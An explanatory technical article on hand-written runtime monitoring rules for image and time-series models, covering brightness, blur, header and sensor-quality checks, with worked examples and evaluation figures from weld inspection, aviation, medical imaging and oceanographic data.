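# Hand-written rules for monitoring the inputs and outputs of image and time-series models

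## What a rule-based monitor checks and where it sits

A rule-based monitor is software that runs alongside a trained machine-learning model while the model is in use. It checks the model's inputs and outputs against rules that a person wrote in advance, and raises an alarm whenever an input or output breaks one. For example, a rule might require the average brightness of a photograph to lie between two limits, or might prohibit a car from disappearing from an object detector's results for a single video frame and then reappearing. Engineers use these monitors with models that classify images, locate objects in camera footage or forecast sensor readings. Much of the published work comes from aviation, driving and factory inspection.

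Safety monitors are older than machine learning. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes a mobile factory robot that must not collide with a human. Its designers turn this objective into a check that compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser senses. The check is easy to write because the laser measures distance directly. But no simple formula over a camera's raw pixel values gives the distance to a pedestrian, and a laser cannot tell a pedestrian from another vehicle, so a car that stopped for every laser echo would hardly be usable. Engineers therefore use a learned model for perception, and they need a way to tell when the model is wrong.

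### No answer key at run time

In testing, errors can be counted by comparing the model's outputs with the correct labels, but in use there are no labels. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists four ways an object detector can fail on a single image: it can miss an object, report one that is not there, or give an object the wrong class or the wrong size. Detecting any of these directly would require information about what is really in front of the camera, and a system with that information would not need the model. A monitor therefore has to use indirect evidence: a second sensor, facts about the domain such as the laws of motion, or the agreement of successive outputs with one another. The paper adds the network's internal activity as another source, though hand-written rules seldom use it.

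The model's own confidence score is a poor substitute for a monitor. Cheng and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten digits and then fed them 10,000 pictures of clothing. About 4,000 of the pictures received a probability of 0.95 or more for some digit.

How much a single error matters depends on the system around the model. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, point out that a model with 99% accuracy still gives one wrong answer in a hundred. In their industrial experience, one wrong answer does not lead directly to an accident, because the designers have removed all single points of failure. They worry about a model that keeps failing long enough for a second fault to coincide with the first. Their argument relies on design practice from aviation, and it does not apply to products whose designers have not removed single points of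 failure.

### One image and one sensor reading

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitored detector that finds the runway in images from a camera in an aircraft's nose during final approach. It was tested on synthetic landing images, each of which comes with the aircraft's position and attitude. In flight, satellite positioning and inertial sensors would supply these data. The input rules set allowed ranges for six quantities, including distance to the runway (0.08 to 3 nautical miles), roll angle (within 10 degrees either way) and pitch (8 degrees nose-down to level). If the roll angle is 14 degrees, the monitor rejects the image before the detector runs.

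An image that passes the input rules goes to the detector, which returns a box around the runway. Output rules can then check that the box has plausible proportions for a runway and doesn't jump across the picture from one frame to the next. Engineers call some rules of this kind model assertions.

In a monitor for a time-series model, input rules run before the model and output rules run after it. Suppose a model forecasts the pressure in a pipeline ten minutes ahead, and a new reading of 6.2 bar arrives. Input rules check that the reading is recent, that it lies within the range the instrument can measure, and that it is not identical to all of the last fifty readings, since that would suggest a frozen sensor. The model then forecasts 6.4 bar. An output rule compares the forecast with the current pressure and raises an alarm if the difference is larger than the pumps could produce in ten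 minutes.

A controller sits downstream of both the model and the monitor. In Kaakai and Raffi's design, it computes a "safe output" from the model's output and the monitor's verdict. It can accept the model's answer, reject it and pass on nothing, or hand over to a fallback. For the pipeline, a fallback might be a straight line through the recent readings or a call to the operator. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes an automated vehicle whose controller leaves out the inconsistent perception models when several disagree, and switches to a perception path that uses no AI when a scene contains objects unlike the training data.

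Good fallbacks for cameras are hard to find. Ferreira and colleagues note that the usual choices are to return control to a human driver, which is dangerous when there is no time to react, or to brake hard, which may be dangerous on a motorway. *Physical AI* (2026) stresses that an alarm alone does not prevent harm. A fault in a sensor shared by the monitor and the fallback can also make both fail. For example, if a camera freezes and keeps sending the same good picture of a runway, the picture will satisfy a brightness rule and the detector will keep finding the runway in it.

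Where a rule sits determines what it can detect. An input rule can be checked without running the model and works with any model, but for the same reason it carries no information about a particular model's weaknesses. An output rule checks the result that the rest of the system will act on. A rule could also sit inside the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) attributes to EASA, the European aviation regulator, a distinction between monitoring the input, the output and the model's internal representation of the situation. People who write rules by hand mostly avoid the model's internals because, as Dario and colleagues observe, a condition on a neuron's value means nothing in terms of system safety.

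### Unfamiliar inputs and the operational design domain

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the data on which the model was trained. Such inputs can come from covariate shift or semantic shift. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their correct answers, as when the same street is seen at dusk or the same weld through a smeared lens. Semantic shift changes what inputs contain, as when a dog crosses the road in front of a model that never learned the class "dog". Ferreira and colleagues instead call a new class "novelty" and use "semantic shift" for known classes in strange forms, such as an overturned truck. Hand-written image rules handle covariate shift far better, because brightness and blur are easy to measure, whereas nobody can write down what every unknown object looks like.

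There is no clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) reports one classifier's accuracy on a set of small test photographs as they were brightened. Accuracy was 93.7% on the originals and fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. These figures don't show when the pictures stop being ordinary. An engineer can avoid that question by setting a validity range, the interval of a measured quantity within which the model's performance is acceptable. The range ends near factor 2 if 80% accuracy is enough, and at a lower factor if the application needs 90%.

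Designers also define an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which they intend the model to work, such as weather, location and time of day. The ODD can differ from the training data. Dario and colleagues compared their 12,212 training images with the position and attitude limits for a landing, found that only 7,868 (about 64%) were within them, and discarded the rest before training. Their ODD also required clear daylight without fog or rain, but the image records held no weather information, so the monitor could check only position and attitude.

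### Robustness and two kinds of stability

Robustness is a model's ability to keep acceptable performance when inputs are degraded or altered. ISO/IEC 24029-3, a draft standard on statistical methods for assessing neural networks from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025), distinguishes robustness inside the intended domain from robustness outside it. For a speech recogniser designed for the German spoken in Germany, a cheap microphone tests robustness inside the domain, while an Austrian speaker tests robustness outside it.

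Stability is a narrower property, and the word has two easily confused senses. The draft defines it as the "ability of an AI system to produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input". In this sense, called perturbation stability, a photograph should keep the same class after a little noise is added. Numerical outputs can't be expected to match exactly, and the draft has a separate term, sensitivity, for outputs that stay within a certain neighbourhood. Testing perturbation stability at run time means running the model again on an altered copy of the input, which takes time and computing power.

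The definition may still change. ISO lists the document as under development, at stage 40.60, the close of voting on the draft. The Serbian standards body says it reached that stage on 28 April 2026.

Temporal stability means that successive outputs do not switch or oscillate while the thing observed stays the same. A classifier lacks it if it calls one motionless part sound, then faulty, then sound again. Kaakai and Raffi regard unexpected oscillation as a possible early sign of failure. To detect it, the monitor must store several outputs and compare them. The two properties often fail together, because a fixed camera delivers slightly different pixels in every frame, and a model that is sensitive to such small changes will switch between outputs.

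### Unfamiliar, wrong and unstable

An unfamiliar input, a wrong answer and an unstable output are separate events, and any of them can occur without the others.

The model may handle an out-of-distribution (OOD) input correctly. In the heaviest artificial fog that Dario and colleagues applied, the runway detector was right on about 71% of the images, yet a monitor that compared simple image properties with those of the training data rejected about 95% of all the images.

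A model may give a wrong answer on a familiar input. The classifier that Guérin and colleagues tested misclassified about 6% of the unaltered photographs, including an ordinary picture of a frog. No brightness limit would have stopped the frog picture, because nothing was wrong with the image.

A stable output can also be wrong. Cheng and colleagues consider a driving system that processes ten images a second and, from some moment on, fails to perceive an object in the road in every image. Each output then agrees with the one before, so a rule against flicker does not trigger. The car keeps moving, and if another check finds the error too late, full braking will no longer prevent a collision.

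### Other ways of checking a model

Hand-written rules belong to a larger family of checks, and the borders need some care.

A statistical drift test compares a batch of recent inputs with the training data and estimates whether the two still come from the same distribution. In *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) distinguish a single outlier from drift, which appears over a sequence of inputs. A drift test can't reject a single dark image immediately, as a brightness rule can, but it may reveal that images have been growing darker over a month, well before any of them crosses the rule's limit.

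Learned OOD detectors use data to set the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. One common design trains a second network to compress and rebuild images, and treats a badly rebuilt image as unfamiliar. Such a detector can respond to content that no one could describe in a rule, but an engineer can't look up the reason for an alarm and dispute it. Some monitors fall between learned and rule-based. The one that rejected the foggy runways measures four quantities that people chose: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. Its limits come from the extremes of the training images, and Dario and colleagues class the method as data-driven. It would be rule-based if an engineer had set the limits by testing where the monitored detector fails.

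Before deployment, engineers can verify a network with formal methods, which ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO, 2023) covers. These methods can prove that the network keeps a property such as stability for every input in a specified region. The proof does not extend to inputs outside that region, and it is finished before the first real input arrives. A monitor cannot guarantee such a property, but it examines the inputs that do arrive. Dario and colleagues also consider it an advantage of written rules that engineers can verify and certify them.

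### Counting good and bad alarms

Engineers judge a monitor by running it on labelled data, where they know which answers were wrong. The rules on position and attitude for the runway detector give a real example. Dario and colleagues tested them on 2,212 images and counted the detector as wrong on an image if it missed the runway or drew a box that did not match it closely. They report their results as shares of all images, which convert to these approximate counts:

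| | Detector wrong | Detector right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 102 | 352 | 454 |
| No alarm | 345 | 1,413 | 1,758 |
| Total | 447 | 1,765 | 2,212 |

Precision, the share of alarms raised by real failures, is 22% (102 of 454). Recall, the share of real failures that raise an alarm, is 23% (102 of 447). The false-alarm rate, the share of correct answers that raise an alarm, is 20% (352 of 1,765).

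The rules predicted the detector's errors only slightly better than chance. The detector was wrong on 20% of all images and on 22% of those the rules rejected. Rejecting 454 images at random would have removed about 92 failures, compared with the 102 the rules removed. The rules did reject images from outside the landing zone, as intended, but the detector was often still right on those images.

Scores also depend on what counts as a failure. The evaluation of Kaakai and Raffi's weld-inspection monitor counted an alarm as correct if the image had medium or heavy degradation, regardless of the model's output. Precision and recall from that test are therefore not comparable with those in the table.

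Even a good monitor can have low precision when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails on one image in a thousand, and a monitor has 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 images, it raises 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so its precision is below 2%. With a camera that delivers ten images a second, the monitor would raise a false alarm about every two seconds.

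## Rules on images before the model uses them

The simplest image rules concern the file. A monitor can check that the file opens, that its timestamp is recent, and that its width, height, colour channels and bit depth are the ones the model expects. Faults of this kind often produce no error message. The software that prepares images for a network usually stretches or crops every picture to a fixed size, so a picture of the wrong shape still reaches the model, but in distorted form. The wrong bit depth can also pass without an error message. A 12-bit camera delivers pixel values up to 4,095, and if the next program lowers every value above 255 to 255, most of the picture turns white.

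Developers can use data to set limits on an image's shape. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, found that limits of 0.85 and 1.48 on aspect ratio worked best on their development images. A long, narrow image outside those limits is unlikely to be a normal chest X-ray.

### Brightness, contrast and sharpness

Rules on pixel values need numbers that a program can compute quickly. For a grey image with N pixels, where each value I(x, y) runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white), the common ones are:

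- Mean brightness: B = (1/N) · Σ I(x, y)
- Saturated share: the number of pixels equal to 0 or 255, divided by N
- Contrast: C = √( (1/N) · Σ (I(x, y) − B)² ), the standard deviation of the pixel values
- Sharpness: V = the variance of L(x, y), where L(x, y) = I(x−1, y) + I(x+1, y) + I(x, y−1) + I(x, y+1) − 4 · I(x, y)

The Laplacian L compares each pixel with its four neighbours. It is zero where the image is flat or changes evenly, and far from zero at an edge. Blur softens edges, which lowers V.

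The share of saturated pixels detects a fault that can be missed by checking only the mean. An image that is half pure black and half pure white has a mean of 127.5, the same as a well-exposed image, but every pixel is saturated and has lost its detail.

A 4 × 4 image illustrates the formulas. Every row reads 50, 50, 200, 200, so the left half is dark and the right half is light. The mean brightness is 125. The second pixel of an inner row has the neighbours 50 (left), 200 (right), 50 (above) and 50 (below). Their sum is 350, and subtracting 4 × 50 gives L = 150. For the pixel to its right, L = −150. Border pixels lack a neighbour, so only the four inner pixels count. Their L values are 150, −150, 150 and −150, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 22,500.

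The table compares this grid with three others.

| Grid | Mean brightness B | Contrast C | Sharpness V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp edge (rows of 50, 50, 200, 200) | 125 | 75 | 22,500 |
| Slight blur (rows of 50, 80, 170, 200) | 125 | 62 | 3,600 |
| Half the light (rows of 25, 25, 100, 100) | 62.5 | 37.5 | 5,625 |
| Plain grey (125) with one inner pixel at 165 | 127.5 | 10 | 6,800 |

Blur cuts V by 84% but leaves the mean brightness unchanged, so a brightness rule can't detect it. Halving the light cuts V by 75% even though the edge stays just as sharp, because V is proportional to the square of the brightness. An engineer can correct for this by dividing V by B², which gives 1.44 for both the sharp edge and its darker copy, and 0.23 for the blurred edge.

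The grey grid is a harder problem because it contains only a speck but scores higher than the blurred edge. The Laplacian responds to specks as well as to real detail. Random noise with standard deviation σ adds about 20σ² to V, so an image that is both noisy and blurred may pass a sharpness rule.

V also depends on the scene. A sharp photograph of a blank wall has a lower V than a slightly blurred photograph of a hedge. One remedy is to compare each image with a reference from the same scene. *HALLELUAI* (2026) describes a video-generation system that checks its own frames. The system calculates the relative drop in sharpness, (V₁ − min V)/V₁, where V₁ is the sharpness of the first frame, and fails the clip if the drop exceeds a limit. It also limits how far contrast and brightness may rise or fall from a reference.

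The order of such checks affects which reason is logged for a failure. *HALLELUAI* checks sharpness first, and a clip that fails more than one check keeps the first reason. Halving the light lowers V by 75%, so with a sharpness limit of, say, 50%, a lighting fault would be logged as blur.

### Motion blur, noise and camera faults

When the camera or the object moves during the exposure, the image smears in one direction. A rule can check for this by comparing Gx, the mean squared difference between horizontal neighbours, with Gy, the same quantity for vertical neighbours. Horizontal motion averages pixels along each row, so it usually lowers Gx more than Gy, and an unusual ratio suggests a smear. Gx is 7,500 in the sharp grid above and 3,300 in the blurred grid, while Gy is 0 in both. A vertical smear would change neither number, because the picture is the same from top to bottom.

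The ratio therefore works only for scenes with edges in both directions, and its normal value varies from scene to scene. That matters less on a production line, where every image shows the same kind of part from the same angle.

The camera's exposure time provides another check on motion blur. The blur's length is the object's speed across the image multiplied by the exposure time. If a part moves at 2,000 pixels a second and the exposure lasts 5 milliseconds, the blur is 10 pixels long. A limit on exposure time works for any scene, but the engineer has to know the object's speed to set it.

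A program can estimate noise by subtracting a smoothed copy of the image from the original and taking the standard deviation of what remains. It should use only the flattest patches, because texture elsewhere would count as noise. A rule can set an upper limit on noise, but too little noise can also make a quality measure unreliable. In *Global-to-local image quality assessment in optical microscopy* (2025), a score built from conventional formulas ranked blurred microscope images as the best in the set. The blurred images contained no noise, and some of these formulas need a little noise to work properly. A trained network ranked the same images lower.

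To detect a frozen camera, the monitor needs at least two frames. It can compute the mean absolute difference between the current frame and the previous one:

D = (1/N) · Σ |I_now(x, y) − I_previous(x, y)|

Sensor noise keeps D, the difference between consecutive frames, slightly above zero even when nothing moves, so a D of exactly zero suggests a frozen feed. But strong video compression can remove the noise and produce identical frames from a working camera, so the rule should require several such frames in a row or also check whether the camera's frame counter is advancing.

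A lens cap is easy to detect because it lowers brightness, contrast and sharpness together, but averages over the whole image can hide a partial obstruction. For example, a black patch over a quarter of an image lowers a mean brightness of 120 to about 90, and plenty of ordinary images are that dark. A rule can instead divide the image into tiles and raise an alarm if one tile stays flat while the others change. This detects mud on a lens, but a white van parked in one corner of the view could also trigger it.

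### Finding a validity range

A limit on any of these measures should depend on the model, because blur that causes errors in one classifier may not affect another. Engineers can find the limits by degrading labelled test images in small steps and running the model on every version. At each step they record the measured quantity, such as mean brightness, and the model's F1 score. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the model's precision and R is its recall, so it is high only if both are high. A classifier with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 for faulty parts has an F1 score of 0.72.

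The engineers then plot F1 against the measured quantity and set the threshold where the curve drops below the level the application needs. The horizontal axis should show a quantity that the monitor can measure in use. A percentage of original brightness, such as 40%, is unsuitable because engineers know it only in a test. Nobody in a factory knows how far a lamp has dimmed.

*EgoOddball* (2026) includes a small test of this kind on a detector that uses a robot's camera images to predict whether a task will fail. The test measures AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random failure above a random success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detector scored 0.94, 0.91 and 0.77 at 70%, 50% and 30% of the original brightness, and 0.89, 0.46 and 0.47 with blur of width 1, 2 and 3.

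Performance declines gradually as brightness falls, so the brightness limit depends on the score the application needs. With blur, performance collapses somewhere between widths 1 and 2, so a cautious engineer would set the limit at 1 until tests at finer steps had located the drop. The rise from 0.46 to 0.47 is too small to be meaningful in a test on 20 recordings. The confidence interval at 30% brightness ran from 0.54 to 0.95, so the test provides little evidence for where to set a brightness limit.

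Artificial degradation may also differ from real degradation. Multiplying pixel values by 0.3 makes a picture dark, but a real camera in poor light also produces more noise relative to the signal, so the model may fail at a higher brightness than the curve indicates. Ranges found by testing one quantity at a time can also miss combinations. An image that is slightly blurred and slightly dark may be within both ranges and still be too poor for the model. Testing every combination of five brightness levels and five blur levels would show where this happens and takes 25 runs of the test set.

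The limits then need to be tested on images that were not used to set them. *Fast CT anatomic localization algorithm* (2023) used 2,000 CT scans to write rules that exclude unreliable results, and another 2,000 to measure how many unreliable results still got through.

### Weld inspection at Renault

Kaakai and Raffi derived validity ranges for a Renault plant where robots weld parts of rear axles. An operator then inspects photographs of every weld from several cameras and classes the weld as compliant, not compliant or unknown. An "unknown" leads to a deeper technical evaluation. Nearly all the welds are good, so the operator's attention is likely to slip, and Renault developed a classifier to make a preliminary assessment. The European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection* describes the inspection as still a human operator's job, for legal reasons connected with user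 safety.

The monitor uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. After a study with Renault's representatives, Kaakai and Raffi chose to check brightness and blur, the two image properties they considered most important for the classifier's performance. They set the validity range for brightness by experiment, running the classifier on artificially altered images and plotting its F1 score against brightness. F1 dropped sharply outside a certain band, which became the validity range. They report the same pattern for blur. Each rule applies to one image at a time because the planned rules over past and future windows were still in development.

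LNE, a French calibration, testing and certification laboratory, independently evaluated the rules on 11,000 randomly selected images. It graded the degradation (which it called noise) in each image as none, slight, medium or important. An alarm counted as correct if the degradation was medium or important, and false otherwise.

| Degradation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical motion blur | 0.68 | 0.90 |
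| Horizontal motion blur | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Too dark | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Too bright | 0.75 | 1.0 |

Nearly all the clearly degraded images triggered an alarm. Between a fifth and a third of the alarms were false by LNE's definition, and Kaakai and Raffi accept that this is too many.

LNE scored the monitor without taking the classifier's answers into account. It counted an alarm on a fairly dark photograph as a success even if the classifier had judged the weld correctly and the alarm would only cause an extra inspection. If the monitor raised no alarm on a slightly dark photograph, LNE counted that as correct even when the classifier had passed a bad weld.

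The results show that the rules can recognise dark, bright and blurred images. They do not show what share of the classifier's mistakes the monitor catches or how many correct answers it rejects. Kaakai and Raffi stress recall because missing a bad weld is worse than raising a false alarm. But the recall of 1.0 for bright images means only that the monitor raised an alarm for every clearly overexposed photograph.

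The false alarms are hard to interpret because Kaakai and Raffi set their limits from the classifier's F1 curve, while LNE used its own grades to separate slight from medium degradation. If an image with slight degradation lay outside the validity range, LNE counted a justified alarm as an error. The monitor's precision would also fall on a production line where degraded photographs are rarer than in LNE's test.

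A different scoring method would answer the question about mistakes. *Dimensionality Reduction for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation* (2023), which studies a network that outlines the liver in MRI scans, labelled a scan as out-of-distribution if the network's outline scored below 95% on a standard measure of overlap with the correct one. For the welds, an evaluator would compare the classifier's answer with an inspector's verdict on each photograph. Renault already had the labelled photographs of past welds it had used for training, so such a test looks feasible.

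### Quality measures and the model's mistakes

Image engineers have developed many general quality scores, most of which are designed to match human opinion of image quality. NIQE, one example in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, needs neither an undamaged reference image nor a list of expected defects. Such scores would be convenient to use in rules if they also predicted a model's mistakes.

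Drenkow and Unberath (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics*, found that image quality scores barely predict whether a classifier's answer is right. They used 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, in versions with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. They computed four quality scores for each version and tested each score separately. Across three classifiers, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was between 0.48 and 0.60. When they corrupted only 1% to 20% of the photographs, and less severely, the best of the four scores had an average AUROC of 0.57.

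Their explanation is that quality and correctness may depend on different features of the image. A score that matches human taste may change with grain in the sky, which does not affect the classifier, but not with a loss of texture that does. A score tied to the task worked much better. Using the highest class probability from a second trained classifier raised the AUC to between 0.81 and 0.85, though that score is not a hand-written measure.

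These results are weaker evidence against validity ranges than they appear to be. One of the four scores, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and is closely related to V. Noise raises it and blur lowers it, and both cause mistakes. Drenkow and Unberath made their predictions with logistic regression, which can only treat higher scores as always better or always worse. A validity range has a lower and an upper limit, so it can reject images that score too low or too high. It is also derived from the performance of the monitored model.

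*RetinaGuard* (Sulman, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence for input rules, from a test on photographs of the retina. It places a quality gate in front of a diagnostic model. The gate computes nine features chosen by people, including sharpness, brightness, contrast and the share of clipped pixels, and combines them into one distance from a set of ordinary images. The limit is set from data, at the 99th percentile of the distances for those images. If a photograph is above the limit, the gate refers it for review before the model runs.

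Sulman and colleagues called a decision unsafe if the model missed a disease or was wrong about whether the eye was normal. They set the system to accept unsafe decisions on about 5% of all images, then corrupted the photographs. The highest rate under any corruption was 53.1% without the gate and 28.0% with it. The 28.0% came from severe loss of contrast, which the nine features only partly detected. With a weaker version of the diagnostic model, the gate lowered the highest rate from 60.2% to 7.7%.

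The gate helped because the system's other warning signs failed on bad images. Under severe blur, 72.0% of the model's decisions were unsafe, yet the system estimated the risk at 0.125, lower than its estimate of 0.357 for clean images. That estimate relied heavily on the model's own uncertainty, which a sharpness rule doesn't use.

The stronger model still made unsafe decisions on 35.8% of clean photographs. Adding the quality features improved the prediction of those errors by only 0.006 in AUROC, which was not statistically significant. The gate also took 27 milliseconds per image, compared with 20 for one run of the diagnostic model, so even simple measures can add noticeable delay.

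Quality rules also miss defects that their measures don't cover. Selby and colleagues' quality score flagged only 34.0% of poor chest X-rays and passed 96.7% of acceptable ones. Most of the poor X-rays it missed had scratches or missing pixels. When Selby and colleagues excluded those images, the score flagged all the remaining poor X-rays, including blurred and low-contrast ones.

### Rules on medical-scan headers

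Most medical scanners store images in the DICOM format, whose header records facts such as the type of scan, the body part and the thickness of each slice. A header rule can reject the wrong type of scan without using the pixel data. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) recommends checking that header values agree with one another and are biologically plausible, and lists programs that find missing fields and out-of-range values.

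*Cloud-based large-scale curation of medical imaging data using AI segmentation* reports how such rules worked on 203,087 series of CT images. The rules removed 65,181 localizers, which are quick overview images for planning a scan, and 7,669 series with fewer than 50 slices. They also removed 3,985 series with inconsistent geometry, 161 that used JPEG compression, and 3 that lacked a recorded position. Of the 126,088 series that passed, 35 failed conversion to another format. In 31 of those, slices within the series had conflicting image types, which another rule could check for. The test shows that the rules select usable files, but it did not measure whether a model processes them correctly.

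Header rules depend on complete and correct header entries. Selby and colleagues found that one field, the series description, gave the direction of view for only 56.5% of 22,274 chest X-rays. Of the entries that gave it, 2.9% would have led to a side view being taken for a frontal one. A rule that accepts only X-rays described as frontal would reject more than two-fifths of the images for lack of information and still admit some side views. *An open-source, automated machine learning approach for large-scale image retrieval* reports a similar gap in chest CT, where about 85% of studies had some indication of a contrast agent but fewer than 70% recorded when the injection started and ended.

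A monitor can check some header entries against the image, such as the number of rows. Harder comparisons need a trained network. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026) describes one that scores how well an MRI scan matches its header. As the researchers corrupted more of the header, the average score fell steadily.

The system should also record why it rejects an image. In *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, software for detecting blood clots in the lungs rejected or failed to analyse 61 of 5,042 CT scans. Reviewers traced 27 of these to the wrong body part and could not explain the other 34. *Artificial intelligence for ophthalmic vessel segmentation* recommends storing the confidence or the reason for failure with every result. It also recommends rejecting images outside the validated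 range or sending them to a person.

A header field can have a validity range too. *TCIA Radiology Image Processing for AI and Radiomics* excludes CT series with slices thicker than 10 millimetres, partly because such series are often overview images or summaries. That limit may be far too high for a particular model. Soliman (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested a lung-nodule detector on 21 scans with 126 nodules. The detector found 45.2% of the nodules in the original scans, 41.3% with simulated 3-millimetre slices, and 26.2% with simulated 5-millimetre slices, which the 10-millimetre limit would allow.

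Noise mattered much less. When Soliman added noise to imitate a quarter of the original radiation dose, the detector still found 41.3% of the nodules, so a strict noise rule would have rejected many scans for little benefit. The results suggest a thickness limit between 3 and 5 millimetres, but 21 scans are too few to set it more exactly. On two of the scans, the detector found none of the nodules in any condition, including the unaltered originals, so the simulated changes cannot have caused those failures.

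## Rules on time series before the model uses them

A time-series model takes in numbers with timestamps. People who run sensors dealt with faults in such data long before anyone fed it to a model, and oceanographers have published detailed rules for finding those faults. The *Manual for Real-Time Quality Control of In-situ Temperature and Salinity Data* (2020), from the US Integrated Ocean Observing System (IOOS), defines 13 tests for sensors in the water. It belongs to QARTOD (Quality Assurance/Quality Control of Real-Time Oceanographic Data), a project that has also produced manuals for twelve other kinds of measurement, such as waves, wind and water level. IOOS did not write the tests for machine learning, but they need only the raw readings, so a monitor can run them before any model uses the data.

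### The basic checks

In the formulas below, xᵢ is a sensor's reading at time tᵢ, and yᵢ is the reading of a second sensor nearby. The monitor raises an alarm in any of these cases:

- Gap: now − t_last > G, where t_last is the time of the latest reading
- Range: xᵢ < L or xᵢ > U
- Rate of change: |xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁| / (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) > R
- Spike: |xᵢ₋₁ − (xᵢ₋₂ + xᵢ) / 2| > S
- Flat line: each of the previous k − 1 readings lies within ε of xᵢ
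- Neighbour: |xᵢ − yᵢ| > D

The engineer chooses the limits G, L, U, R, S, k, ε and D.

The gap rule compares the last timestamp with the clock, so it can raise an alarm before the next reading arrives. Another rule should require each timestamp to be later than the one before, which catches duplicates and readings that arrive out of order. These checks matter because many forecasting models take a fixed number of past readings and assume even spacing. If a program skips a missing hourly reading without leaving a gap, the last 24 readings cover 25 hours, which slightly distorts the daily cycle in the model's input.

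Many programs fill gaps before the data reach the model, often by repeating the last value. The rules should run before that step, because the gap rule can't detect a filled gap, and the repeated values may trigger the flat-line rule. The rules should also run before any rescaling. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, mention an oil and gas data system that writes −9999 for a missing value. A range rule easily catches that number in the raw data, but rescaling changes it, and limits in degrees or bar no longer apply.

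In IOOS's example of the rate rule, the limit is three standard deviations of the previous 25 hours of readings. The window is long enough to include daily and tidal cycles. The limit adapts to the site, but faults also affect it. If 24 hourly readings are identical and one is 5 °C higher, the standard deviation is about 1 °C, so until the faulty reading leaves the window, a change has to exceed about 3 °C to trigger the rule. Leaving flagged readings out of the calculation avoids this.

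Some sensors fail without their readings becoming constant. The readings from a thermometer wrapped in debris may still vary a little, and a flat-line rule with a small ε will not detect the problem. IOOS has a separate test for too little variation over a longer period. In its example, a standard deviation below 0.5 °C over 12 hours is suspicious, and one below 0.1 °C counts as a failure.

IOOS calls comparing a sensor with its neighbour potentially the most useful test. Ideally, the two sensors use different technology, sit in the same place and are serviced at different times. That is often too expensive, and sensors further apart may correctly give different readings. In the sea, conditions can differ greatly between points a few hundred metres apart horizontally or less than ten metres apart vertically.

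### Ten readings from a harbour

Suppose sensor A reports the temperature of harbour water every hour, and sensor B hangs beside it. The gap limit is 70 minutes. The physical range is −2.5 to 40 °C, and the narrower seasonal range is 12 to 18 °C. The rate limit is 2 °C an hour, the spike limit is 3 °C, and the two sensors may differ by at most 1 °C. Under the flat-line rule, three readings within 0.05 °C of one another count as suspect, and five count as a failure. The range, spike and flat-line limits are examples from the IOOS manual. The other limits and the readings are invented.

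| Time | Sensor A (°C) | Sensor B (°C) | Rules broken by sensor A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | 14.1 | 14.3 | |
| 01:00 | 14.3 | 14.4 | |
| 02:00 | 14.2 | 14.4 | |
| 03:00 | 19.6 | 14.5 | Season, rate, spike, neighbour |
| 04:00 | 14.5 | 14.6 | Rate |
| 05:00 | none | 14.7 | Gap |
| 06:00 | 14.8 | 14.9 | |
| 07:00 | 14.8 | 15.2 | |
| 08:00 | 14.8 | 15.6 | Flat line (suspect) |
| 09:00 | 14.8 | 16.0 | Flat line (suspect), neighbour |
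| 10:00 | 14.8 | 16.3 | Flat line (fail), neighbour |

The spike at 03:00 is well inside the physical range, and only the seasonal range excludes it. The rate rule triggers twice, on the jump up and on the return to normal, although the 04:00 reading is correct. As IOOS notes, this rule does not show which of the two readings is bad.

The spike rule flags the 19.6 °C reading, which lies 5.25 °C from the average of the readings on either side. The good readings at 02:00 and 04:00 lie 2.75 °C and 2.7 °C from the averages of their neighbours, because the spike is part of each average. A limit of 2.5 °C would have flagged all three. The rule also needs the next reading, so its alarm comes an hour late, after a model that forecasts every hour has already used the 19.6 °C reading.

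Sensor A then freezes at 14.8 °C. The value is plausible and never changes, so the range, rate and spike rules raise no alarm. The flat-line rule first triggers at 08:00, when the sensors already differ by 0.8 °C. The neighbour rule triggers an hour later. If the sensor had drifted slowly away from the true temperature instead of freezing, only the neighbour rule could have caught it.

IOOS's own neighbour test instead flags a reading if one sensor changes quickly while the other does not. That test would catch the spike at 03:00 (and wrongly flag 04:00) but miss the frozen sensor, which does not change.

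### "Suspect" and "fail"

QARTOD gives every reading a flag: 1 for pass, 2 for not evaluated, 3 for "suspect or of high interest", 4 for fail and 9 for missing. IOOS requires five of the 13 tests (timing, message format, location, range and season), strongly recommends three (spike, rate and flat-line) and suggests the other five, which include the comparison with a neighbour.

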